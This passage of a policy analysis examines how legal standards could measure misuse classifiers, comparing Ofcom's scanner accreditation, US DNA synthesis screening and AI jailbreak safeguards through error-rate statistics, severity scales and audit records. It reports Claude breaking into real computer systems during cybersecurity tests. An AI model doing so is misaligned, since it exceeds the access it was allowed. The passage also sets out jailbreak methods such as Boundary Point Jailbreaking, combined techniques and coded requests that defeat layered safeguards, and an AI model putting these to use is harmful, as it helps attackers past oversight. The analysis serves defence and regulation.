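The same Act gives Ofcom a more direct power over detection software. Ofcom can send a social media or search company a Technology Notice ordering it to use accredited technology against terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. For terrorist content, the power covers only public posts, but for child sexual abuse material it also covers private messages. Ofcom can instead order a company to use its best endeavours to develop or find a tool for child sexual abuse material that meets the standard.

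A technology becomes accredited when Ofcom, or someone it appoints, finds that it meets government-approved "minimum standards of accuracy", which sounds like a maximum error rate. In December 2024, Ofcom's *Technology Notices to deal with terrorism content and/or CSEA content* (2024) invited views on how to set these standards. One option included independent tests of each tool's performance. MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that Ofcom's final advice, in May 2026, was to rely on an audit of the developer's evidence and not to make independent testing compulsory.

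Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026) explains the audit. The developer answers questions about 16 objectives, which fall under four principles: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. An assessor gives each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 if it has notable limitations, and 0 if it is missing or misleading. The score for an objective is

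score = 100 × points awarded ÷ (5 × number of questions)

The objective on performance metrics must score at least 80. Every other objective must score at least 40, and each principle must score at least 60 across all its questions. If the performance objective had five questions, it would pass with four answers worth 5 points and one worth 1, which score 84, but fail with three worth 5 and two worth 1, which score 68.

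A tool also needs an overall score of at least 60, with the first three principles weighted 30% each and maintainability 10%. This last test can't change any result, because a tool that has already scored at least 60 on every principle averages at least 60 whatever the weights.

None of these figures is an error rate. A developer that thoroughly documents a 70% detection rate might score higher than one that reaches 95% but tests carelessly. The assessor also has to look at the results, not just the paperwork, because the developer must measure the false positive rate and show that the tool can detect the material and suits its intended setting. But the draft sets no limit on misses or false positives, so the assessor has to decide how many are too many.

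Resistance to deliberate attack is one of five objectives under robustness. If all five had the same number of questions, a tool could score 40 on attacks and 65 on each of the others and still reach the required 60. That weighting would suit a misuse classifier poorly, because its most dangerous users are the ones looking for a jailbreak.

Ofcom explains in an annex to its consultation that independent testers would need both illegal and harmless material, and would have to reduce the risk that developers had already used the same material to build their tools. Illegal images are hard to collect lawfully. An audit avoids that problem, but the regulator then depends on tests that the developer designed and ran.

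No company had received a notice by the end of 2025, because the government had not yet approved any standards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications presented to Parliament its Annual Report on Notices* (2026). The UK government published its *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September 2026, almost three years after the Act became law. Ofcom must still accredit a tool and decide that an order is necessary and proportionate before it can require a company to use that tool.

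A company that runs an accredited tool as ordered has presumably obeyed the notice even if the tool misses an image. But under Ofcom's draft, accreditation doesn't show that the tool complies with other laws or count as an endorsement.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make synthetic DNA for laboratories check who is buying and compare each order with sequences linked to dangerous microbes and toxins, known as sequences of concern. This screening is the closest of these regimes to a misuse classifier for biology, because the companies are trying to serve researchers without supplying someone who wants to start an epidemic.

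The US government recommended nucleic acid screening as voluntary good practice in 2010. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), a 2023 executive order made screening a condition of federal research funding, and a 2025 order reversed this. The 2024 framework let suppliers choose their own screening software, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Suppliers were to apply standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) where these existed.

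A new national policy replaced that framework on 5 November 2026. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* says the policy "moves federal nucleic acid synthesis screening toward a more formal verification system". It relies less on suppliers vouching for themselves. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy from suppliers on a public list. To get on the list, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of genetic code) with NIST-verified software. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

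NIST will write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and test both the software and the suppliers by trying to get past their checks, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit. NIST could therefore set a minimum detection rate and change it later without a new law. Laboratory machines that print DNA will have to refuse any job that verified software hasn't authorised, except during limited offline use.

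The main penalties fall on the buyer. A funded researcher who breaks the rules can lose their current funding immediately and be ineligible for federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. These penalties enforce the buying process, so a university that buys from a listed supplier hasn't broken the buying rule just because the supplier's software made a mistake.

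The policy has large gaps. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and NIST's duties depend on funding it may not get. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, cites a warning from Kevin Esvelt of MIT that someone could split an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins points out that the policy leaves older DNA printers in use and that there are other ways to alter DNA. NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier, and two bipartisan bills would move toward that.

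International standards may help close the geographical gap. ISO 20688-2, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for makers of synthetic genes, has covered screening since 2024. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends aligning US rules with ISO's and building on NIST's benchmarks, which measure what screening tools can do. The UK, the EU and New Zealand have their own initiatives. Hopkins expects foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, even without a treaty.

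### When AI redesigned the proteins

Screening software mainly checks whether a sequence resembles known threats, so it can miss a dangerous protein whose sequence looks unfamiliar. AI design tools can now produce such sequences. In a study led by Microsoft, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported that thousands of redesigned variants had got past existing software (*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Science, 2025).

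The researchers worked with four commercial DNA synthesis companies on the tests and repairs, according to *The Paraphrase Project*, a page by Eric Horvitz, one of the paper's authors. After the repairs, the tools missed 3% of the most dangerous sequences, according to the trade publication GlobalSpec.

Like Anthropic's 99% for the technique in Amazon's report, the 97% measures how well a fix works against a known problem. The DNA figure is somewhat better evidence, because several organisations ran and discussed the same tests, and a scientific journal published the results. But the 97% is correct only if the study's computer predictions identified the most dangerous sequences, and it is unclear how the proteins would behave in reality. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre raised the harder problem of predicting dangerous proteins that nobody has yet created.

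Before this study, a regulator could have tested the same software on natural sequences and given it an excellent score. That score would have been correct for the test but a poor guide to what an attacker could get past the software with a protein design tool.

### Should the standard be a number?

| | UK age checks | UK accredited scanners | US DNA screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Highly effective, judged on four criteria | Evidence scored against 16 objectives in the May 2026 draft | Verified software, plus customer checks |
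| Maximum error rate | None | None in the draft | Left to NIST's standards |
| Who tests | The provider or its supplier | The developer, whose evidence Ofcom or its appointee grades | NIST |
| Effect of one miss | No automatic breach | Probably no breach if the company ran the tool as ordered | No automatic penalty for the buyer |

With a numerical standard, a company can tell in advance whether it complies, a customer can compare products, and a regulator can't easily be lenient with a company it has grown close to. Hopkins lists that kind of regulatory capture among the risks for DNA screening. Under a test like "highly effective", a small company may spend heavily on lawyers and still not know whether it complies.

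But a numerical threshold needs a test, and someone has to keep making the test harder. A legislature that wrote "97% of sequences of concern" into a statute would also have to define those sequences, and its definition would go out of date when the next design tool came out. It seems better for the statute to describe the duty in words and for a technical body to set the number and revise the test, as NIST could do for DNA screening. The main weakness of this arrangement is funding, because a body with too few staff will leave an old test in place and companies will keep passing it.

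Even a target that looks clear can be ambiguous. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants 90% of DNA providers to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic attack tests by 2030, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). This target counts providers, not dangerous orders. If nine out of ten providers caught every dangerous order and the tenth caught none, the target would be met, but an attacker could still order from the tenth.

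For that reason, the same strategy aims to keep attackers from learning which providers are weakest. Publishing results conflicts with this aim, because a league table of misuse classifiers would help criminals as well as careful customers choose a provider. A regulator could avoid most of this problem by publishing the pass mark and which classifiers passed, while keeping individual scores and failed test cases confidential.

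### What carries over to misuse classifiers

Shared test sets would be useful because each AI provider mostly reports results from its own tests. Signature Science's *Inter-Tool Analysis of a NIST Dataset* compares several DNA screening tools on the same data. A similar dataset for cybersecurity could hold several thousand harmful and harmless requests and answers, which an outside body could run through every provider's classifier. That body would have to keep part of the set secret and replace it often, or providers would end up training on the test.

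Labelling that set would be harder than labelling faces or genes, because the right label for something like the web server request depends on who sent it. A tester can check an age scanner's estimate against the person's date of birth. A tester can also check whether a gene sequence comes from a listed virus, although the redesigned proteins show that even this can be uncertain.

The meaning of an image can depend on context too. In 2021, Google's systems flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his son for a doctor. Google closed his account, and the police investigated him and concluded that he had committed no crime. In its draft, Ofcom asks developers to compare their tools' results with expert human judgement, especially in complicated cases. This comparison helps when the experts know the context, but an expert who saw only those photographs might have made the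 same mistake as the software.

DNA suppliers avoid much of this problem by labelling the order and judging the customer separately. Software flags a gene from a dangerous virus whoever ordered it, and the supplier then checks whether the buyer is a laboratory with a good reason to have it. An AI test set could work the same way. Testers can run an exploit and, if it works, label it "working exploit" without knowing who asked for it. The classifier's score would then measure how well it recognises a capability, and a verification programme would decide who may have that capability.

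Two checks can also catch more dangerous orders than one. Suppose the software misses 3% of dangerous orders and the customer check wrongly approves 20% of the people who place them. If the two failures are unrelated, 3% × 20% = 0.6% of dangerous orders get through both. If the buyers who can disguise an order are also the ones who can fake a laboratory's credentials, the figure could be as high as 3%. A skilled attacker is likely to be good at both, so multiplying the two rates would probably underestimate how many dangerous orders get through.

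Accreditation would be harder to copy for AI classifiers. Many suppliers can use the same DNA screening software, so NIST can verify it once for all of them. AI providers build their own classifiers and change them so often that a classifier would be replaced before a six-month accreditation was finished. An accrediting body could instead approve the provider's method of testing and updating, then rerun a standard test after each change. Ofcom's draft includes a version of this in its requirements for managing updates.

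The joint repair after the Microsoft study may be the easiest practice for AI providers to borrow. Four competing companies tested the same weakness and helped develop the fixes. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may also work on another's, so if a provider repairs only its own classifier, an attacker may still be able to use the jailbreak on a competitor's model.

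## What error rates can be proved, and which errors matter most?

Suppose a provider handles 100 million requests a day, and 100 of them are harmful. Its classifier detects 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless ones, which is about the flag rate that Anthropic measured on real traffic in December 2025. Every day the classifier stops 99 harmful requests, misses one and flags about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.2% of the requests it flags are harmful.

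If each alert took five minutes to review, the provider would need about 520 reviewers working eight-hour days. If 1,000 requests a day were harmful instead of 100, the same classifier would raise almost the same number of alerts, but 1.9% of them would be real. A regulator therefore needs to know the base rate to judge a classifier by the share of its alerts that are real, and providers can only estimate that rate.

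### Moving the threshold

The table shows what happens when the provider moves the threshold. It assumes that the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of equal width. The middle row matches the example above.

| Threshold | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5,000 a day | About 4 a day | 1.9% |
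| Middle | 50,000 a day | 1 a day | 0.2% |
| Low | 500,000 a day | 1 every 8 or 9 days | 0.02% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle flags about 14,000 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one stopped. Lowering it from middle to low flags about 510,000 more for each. Real scores won't follow curves this neat, but eliminating the last few misses usually requires flagging the most harmless requests per miss. Whether that is justified depends on what an attacker would gain from a miss.

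A provider can learn more from its alerts by counting them per account. Someone who sends 200 harmless requests a day will cause a false alert about every ten days, and has roughly a 1 in 6,500 chance of causing three in one day. An attacker who sends 20 harmful requests is almost certain to cause at least three alerts, even if the classifier catches only half of them. Counting works less well for virologists, because their harmless requests tend to trigger the classifier for the same reason.

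*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic monitoring method that relies on this kind of counting. A short added instruction makes Claude rate each conversation for possible harm after it answers. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the Fable 5 conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. On 100 million conversations a day, a 1% rate would produce a million false alerts, far too many for people to read. According to the Chinese news report *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic groups the flags by customer every night and sends accounts with several serious ones to its safety team.

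### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers send 3,000 independent harmful requests and the classifier catches them all. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^3000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call the general version the rule of three:

highest plausible miss rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of tests

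The rule applies only when the testers find no misses. One miss in 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

At a miss rate of 0.1%, the provider in the example would let one harmful request through every ten days. To show that it lets through no more than one a year, testers would need to run about 110,000 tests without a miss. A smaller set of tests is easy to pass by luck. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a system that fails once in 1,000 tries has a 59% chance of a perfect score on 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark.

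Comparing two versions of a classifier is even harder. Kaur estimates that testers need about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% failure rate and a 0.5% one. A provider needs a test of roughly that size to support a claim that its loosened classifier is as robust as before.

These figures assume that the tests are independent, but test sets often contain many paraphrases of a few ideas. A classifier that catches one paraphrase will probably catch the others. Kaur uses a standard correction:

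effective number of tests = number of tests ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of paraphrases of each idea, and ρ is the correlation between their results. If the 3,000 tests consisted of 120 ideas with 25 paraphrases each, and the correlation were 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 880 independent tests. The upper limit on the miss rate would rise from 0.1% to roughly 0.34%.

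Testers also need a reliable way to tell when an attack has worked. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the nonprofit FAR.AI, compared an automated grader with human experts on 600 responses. The grader overlooked 24% of the responses that the experts considered successful jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If such a grader found no misses in 3,000 tests, the upper limit on the true miss rate would be about 0.13%. MLCommons, an industry body that publishes a jailbreak benchmark, warns that grading errors make version 0.5 of the benchmark unsuitable for high-stakes decisions.

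Even a large, well-graded test bounds the miss rate only for requests like those in the test. Kaur found that two popular benchmarks look quite different from ordinary user queries, but could not compare them with real attacks because no large public collection of real attacks exists.

### Attackers who adapt

Testers often choose their requests in advance, whereas attackers keep changing theirs until one works. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With a 0.1% chance per try, an attacker needs about 1,000 tries to have the same chance. Attackers probably do better than this, because they learn from their failures. Once they find wording that works, they can reuse it, and the classifier may miss nearly all their requests.

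Attackers need little feedback to get harmful prompts past a classifier. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, describes Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) developed in February 2026. The method adds random distortion to harmful prompts until some get past the classifier, and uses the share that get through as a score. It then improves the attack step by step while removing the distortion. A classifier could pass 3,000 fixed tests and still be vulnerable to this method. However, the attack sets off many alerts, so UK AISI recommends monitoring requests in batches as well as one at a time.

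When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a real-time block, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, according to 凤凰网, because attackers could see which wording triggered a block and try something else. Monitoring in the background hides this from them, but they receive the harmful answer before anyone acts.

Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each informed by the last, has run one trial instead of 100. The 198,000 red-team attempts on Anthropic's final Constitutional Classifiers system are therefore not 198,000 independent samples. Participants made one high-risk finding, which would put the rate of such findings below about 0.0024% per attempt if every attempt were independent.

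Cunningham and colleagues estimate that participants spent 1,736 hours on the system. If a typical campaign took 40 hours, that makes about 43 campaigns, none of which produced a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, the provider still couldn't rule out a success rate of about 7%, or seven universal jailbreaks in 100 similar campaigns. This limit would be higher if the participants had shared ideas, and it doesn't apply to more skilled attackers.

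A failed attack is informative only if the same testers would probably have broken a weaker system. If a team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of strong ones, its failure to break a new system multiplies the odds that the system is strong by nine. If the team instead breaks 85% of strong systems, its failure multiplies those odds by only 1.5. Kaur recommends testing the same procedure on a model known to be vulnerable, and notes that developers almost never report results from such tests.

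### Layers that fail together

As with the two checks on DNA orders, multiplying the miss rates of a provider's safeguards underestimates their combined miss rate if the safeguards fail on the same requests. If three safeguards each miss 5% of harmful requests, multiplying gives a combined rate of 0.0125%, or one harmful request in 8,000.

Now suppose that 4% of harmful requests use a code that none of the three layers can read. Each layer misses all of these and about 1% of the rest, so each still misses about 5% overall. But about 4% of harmful requests now get through all three layers, 320 times the share found by multiplying the three miss rates. Attackers will also use the code more once they learn it works.

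For two layers, the correct calculation is

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

Testers have to measure the last term on requests that got past the first layer, or test the whole system at once. They can't use the second layer's overall miss rate for that term.

In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the probe's scores on jailbreak attempts matched a separate classifier's less closely than two separate classifiers' scores matched each other. This doesn't show that the probe and the classifier fail independently, because the researchers trained them on similar data, and an attack missing from that data could get past both.

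### Searching for misses in live traffic

In the first example, the provider misses one harmful request a day among nearly 100 million that it lets through. If reviewers read a random 100,000 of those requests every day, they would expect to find one miss about every 1,000 days.

Banks narrow the search by sampling activity that fell just short of an alert. Suppose the provider handles 3 billion requests in a month, and 3 million score just below the threshold. Reviewers read a tenth of those 3 million and find two harmful requests, which suggests about 20 in the whole group. They also read 300,000 of the remaining requests and find nothing. By the rule of three, up to 0.001% of the remainder could be harmful, so the provider may have missed anywhere from none to 30,000 harmful requests there. A good jailbreak makes a harmful request look safe, so the most dangerous misses may score far below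 the threshold.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly label one harmless request in 1,000 as harmful, this exercise will produce about 600 false finds alongside the two real ones. Several experts might have to check each find, which would add to the cost.

A second detector can help estimate how many harmful requests the main classifier misses. Suppose the classifier catches 90 and the second detector catches 80, including 72 that the classifier also caught. If the two work independently, the estimated total is 90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100. Together they caught 98, so both missed about two. But if another 50 harmful requests used a code that neither could decode, the estimate would still be 100. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed, so a second method can at least show that the first has gaps.

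Anthropic's search for another rare event, Claude breaking into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, shows how much work this can take. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. Misuse by customers would be harder to find because it has no marker as simple as a web address.

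Some traffic is unavailable to developers for sampling. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that flags misuse while conversations stay in the customer's cloud. To estimate how much misuse this system misses, Anthropic would probably need the customer to draw and review a sample of conversations.

### Two ways to rate a jailbreak

A provider that can't find every miss can focus on finding those that would do the most harm. After the June dispute over how serious Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 was, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from level 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to level 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get a provisional level.

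Log4Shell, the 2021 software flaw that Anthropic uses as an example, shows how the axes work. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find the flaw before any other tool could.

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Here it would be high.
- Breadth is the number of targets or types of attack the technique works on. It would be zero if the technique could find only Log4Shell.
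- Ease of weaponization depends on how much effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. It would be zero if a trusted researcher kept the technique confidential, and at its maximum if the technique were public.

Scanners now detect the flaw, so the capability gain is zero. Under Anthropic's rules, scoring stops when the gain is zero, even if the technique is public and easy to use.

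Assessors can raise the provisional level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow technique exposed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the provider had no quick fix, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with others.

CNAS had proposed four axes a few days earlier: universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. They overlap with Anthropic's, but the two proposals omit different things.

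| Question | Anthropic | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How dangerous is the result? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth, within cybersecurity | Universality, within or across fields |
| Does it keep working through a long task? | No separate axis | Depth |
| How much skill does an attack take? | Ease of weaponization | No separate axis |
| Who can get the technique? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

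Depth, or how many steps a jailbreak keeps working for, should be measured separately because a cyberattack may take dozens of steps. If a jailbreak works 90% of the time at each of 50 independent steps, the chance of getting through all of them is about 0.5%. At 99% per step, the chance is about 61%. An attacker can retry a failed step, but every retry gives the provider another chance to notice. CNAS notes that the UK institute found a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours, but took days to extend it to longer tasks in which the model acts by itself.

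A public jailbreak is also less urgent if only an expert can turn it into an attack than if anyone can paste it into a chat window. CNAS's diffusion axis covers only part of that difference. A scale for legal use would probably need to measure both depth and ease of weaponization.

### Where severity ratings could go wrong

Adding up the scores can hide important differences. Suppose there are four axes, each scored from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that gives expert-level help but scores zero on the other axes gets the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis, although the second gives an attacker far less help. Assessors could raise the first jailbreak's rating, but then the result would depend on their judgment rather than the formula.

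Scoring discoverability gives providers an incentive to persuade researchers to stay silent, because silence keeps the score low. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that nondisclosure agreements suppress findings and that companies have an incentive to play down their severity. Both have a stake in the matter, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

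Independent scoring of jailbreaks would help. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that a scale run by the companies being evaluated will lack credibility, and favours handing it to an industry standards body such as OWASP, a software security organisation. (The article's author helped found OWASP's scoring project for AI flaws.) CNAS would give the job to the National Security Agency and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try it on other companies' models. Government scoring also has a conflict of interest, because the Commerce Department issued the order against Fable 5. A panel that includes outside experts and publishes its reasons after the provider has fixed the problem would be easier to trust.

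The two sides in the June dispute in effect disagreed about where the bypass falls on this scale. Anthropic says that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report. If so, the capability gain was zero and the bypass was level 0. If the officials who described access to Mythos's full cyber abilities were right, it was near the top. The scale alone can't settle this. An assessor would have to give several models the same task with the same amount of expert help, and decide how much weight to give to time saved. A model that finds in an hour what a skilled person would find in a month gives no new ability to someone who has a month, but it could let a criminal group attack many more targets.

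The severity of a jailbreak also depends on what attackers can already get elsewhere, which changes over time. Timm and colleagues estimated that an attacker with their tools could find a universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for about $58. A jailbroken Grok might then be able to write the same exploit as Fable. If that exploit counts as available elsewhere, one company's weak safeguards lower the severity of every other company's failures. If it doesn't, a provider may have to block help that attackers can easily get from a competitor. Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with scanners, public exploit frameworks and "comparable publicly deployed resources", which doesn't settle whether a competitor's jailbroken model counts.

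A legal standard should at least specify the date for comparing an answer the classifier missed with what other tools could provide. The fairest choice is probably the day of the miss. A provider could then not excuse an old failure because other tools had since caught up, and a regulator could not treat an answer that was already commonplace by then as dangerous because it had once been new.

Software security practitioners have learned not to rely too much on severity scores. Organisations have long rated flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which Anthropic's scale is based on. Resilient Cyber explains that the US cybersecurity agency stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS because the score does not measure whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. A given jailbreak is likewise much less serious in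 a customer-service chatbot than in a model that controls a company's servers.

### Which measures could a legal standard use?

A regulator could require a detection rate for each level of severity, because a good overall rate can hide the worst misses, as it can with age scanners. Suppose testers send 960 low-severity requests and 40 critical ones, and the classifier catches 950 of the low-severity requests and 20 of the critical ones. It detects 97% of all the requests but misses half of the critical ones. Zhang and colleagues already report separate figures for high-priority conversations, so a provider can produce such a breakdown. However, Anthropic's scale rates jailbreak techniques, so a regulator would have to adapt it to rate individual requests.

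The standard should also specify how strong the evidence must be. Even if the classifier caught all 40 critical requests, its true miss rate for such requests could be as high as 7%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the provider would need 299 independent tests with no misses, or about 470 with one miss. This is feasible if outside experts write the tests and keep them secret. The result would apply only to requests like those in the test, so a regulator would need another measure for attackers who adapt.

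That measure could be the effort an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports that for some models this rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months, although testers eventually broke every system. CNAS reports that the UK institute took six hours to find one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Requiring that nobody ever succeed would be unrealistic. Resilient Cyber notes that in June 2026 Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of safeguards can stop every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how long an attacker must search, and a provider can make the search longer.

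Timm and colleagues measure effort in dollars. They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, and tried 1,000 random combinations on each model. A combination counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry or cybersecurity. The estimated cost is roughly

price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts needed to check each combination

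They assume that an attacker tries each combination on eight requests, drops the ones that mostly fail and tests the rest on about 100 more. They give near-duplicate jailbreaks less weight than distinct ones. In July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak this way cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate with 95% confidence that finding one would cost at least $14,200.

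These figures are useful for comparing providers, but that minimum is easy to misread. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the rule of three means that up to 0.3% of all combinations could still work, or about 300,000 of the 100 million. The researchers also left out methods that adapt to the model's responses, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says the result "is not a certificate of safety".

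Any measure of effort also depends on who does the testing. In the same study, 385 of the 500 combinations chosen by one experienced tester were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, compared with 63 of the 1,000 random ones. A law that required 100 hours of testing would mean little unless it also required testers with a record of breaking weaker systems. The law would also need regular updates, because new tools can reduce a week of work to an afternoon.

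Time to detect and repair matters because a jailbreak does more harm the longer it works. If criminals use a jailbreak for 20 harmful requests a day, a provider that closes it in two days lets through 40, while one that takes 60 days lets through 1,200. Measuring this time doesn't require counting every harmful request, and it would also expose failures that an accuracy test can't detect, such as a classifier being off. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 11 months, during 133 million exchanges with contractors, though the risk from contractors was probably much lower than from the public.

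It is hard to decide when the deadline for fixing a jailbreak should start. If it starts when somebody reports the jailbreak, a provider that never looks for jailbreaks will appear to respond quickly. If it starts at the first misuse, the provider needs logs that go back that far, and Anthropic's 30-day retention period for models like Fable may be too short. A regulator could set the deadline from the report and test detection separately by having someone use a new jailbreak without warning the provider. A short deadline should allow a temporary fix, such as blocking a whole topic, because a precise repair may take weeks.

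Temporary fixes can last, however, which is one reason to consider a ceiling on false positives. Without one, a provider could meet any detection target by blocking nearly everything. A regulator could check compliance with a fairly small sample. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, 100,000 harmless requests should produce about 50 false positives, which is enough to estimate the rate reasonably well.

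A classifier could meet a ceiling on the overall false positive rate and still block most requests from the people the ceiling most needs to protect. Suppose virologists send 50,000 of the 100 million daily requests, and the classifier blocks 40,000 of them. The AI system would be nearly useless to virologists, but these blocks would add only 0.04 percentage points to the overall false positive rate. The law would also have to specify whether blocks inside the safety margin count toward the ceiling.

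A fixed ceiling on false positives could be dangerous during an emergency. If a new jailbreak starts to spread, the provider may need to block far more harmless requests for a few days, and it shouldn't have to choose between breaking the ceiling and leaving the jailbreak open. Requiring providers to publish false positive rates for each field, and to justify any large increase that lasts more than a few weeks, would protect users with less risk. Customers can leave a provider that blocks too much, if they know about it and have an alternative. People harmed by an attacker can't protect themselves by switching providers, so the case for a binding limit is stronger for severe misses than for false positives.

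## What records and audits would show that a classifier works?

An AI provider can reliably answer an examiner's questions about a past request only if its staff recorded the answers at the time. Suppose an examiner visits in March and picks a request from the previous October. A user asked for a working exploit, and the model answered because the classifier scored the request 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.5. The examiner asks whether the provider's rules prohibited that answer in October, why the threshold was 0.5, which version of the classifier was running, whether anyone had already reported the trick the user used, and who approved the system.

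### The evidence file

Most of the file would look familiar to someone who inspects banks under New York's Part 504 rule.

| Item | What it should contain | Nearest counterpart in bank or export compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of blocked conduct | The rules and examples in force on each date | Partial: banks and exporters apply lists that governments write |
| Reason for each threshold | The alternatives considered, with expected misses and false positives | Part 504's record of thresholds and assumptions |
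| Test sets and results | Who wrote the tests, how many were independent, which requests got through | Part 504 testing, the FCA's synthetic names |
| Version history | Which classifier and threshold ran on each platform, and every outage | Part 504's control of changes |
| Decision log | The score, version and action for each request | Payment and export records |
| Alerts and appeals | Who reviewed each alert, how long it waited, what users said about wrongful blocks | Part 504's alert procedures, but nothing in them on appeals |
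| Jailbreak reports | Dates of the report, the temporary fix, the repair and the retest | None for outsiders' reports, though Part 504 requires records of known faults |
| Sign-off | A named officer and the documents that officer reviewed | Part 504's annual certification |

An AI provider sets its own rules for what to block, so the examiner needs a dated copy of every version. Otherwise the provider could loosen a rule after an attack and claim it had always allowed the answer that the classifier failed to block.

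The file also needs a record of what other tools could do on the day of each serious miss. An AI provider can point to weaker models that would have written the same exploit, but this is convincing only if somebody tried those models at the time. Banks have no use for such a record, because a bank can't excuse a payment to a sanctioned person by showing that another bank would have made it.

Auditors need more than one set of results per model. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, recommends separate reporting for each major way of offering a model, because safeguards can differ between platforms and levels of access. For example, a detection rate for the public version of Fable is weak evidence of the detection rate for an approved customer's version of Mythos.

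The examiner should start from the October request and look for the rule, the version and the reason for the threshold. They should also start from a change in the threshold and check whether the test results predate it. A memo written the week after an attack is poor evidence of why the provider made a decision before the attack.

### From documents to a safety case

A safety case connects these documents to a conclusion. The UK Ministry of Defence's standard, which *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* quotes, defines it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A developer can argue that its model cannot do the dangerous thing, or that the model can but the safeguards prevent it. Fable's provider has to make the argument about safeguards, since approved users get exploits from the same underlying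 model.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives guidance on building that argument. The developer first states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then describes the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work and plans regular reassessments. Finally, it decides whether all this justifies its claim, and ideally shows the reasoning to outsiders who can criticise it. Writing the requirement before running the tests makes it harder to choose one that the results happen to meet, though the choice is still the developer's.

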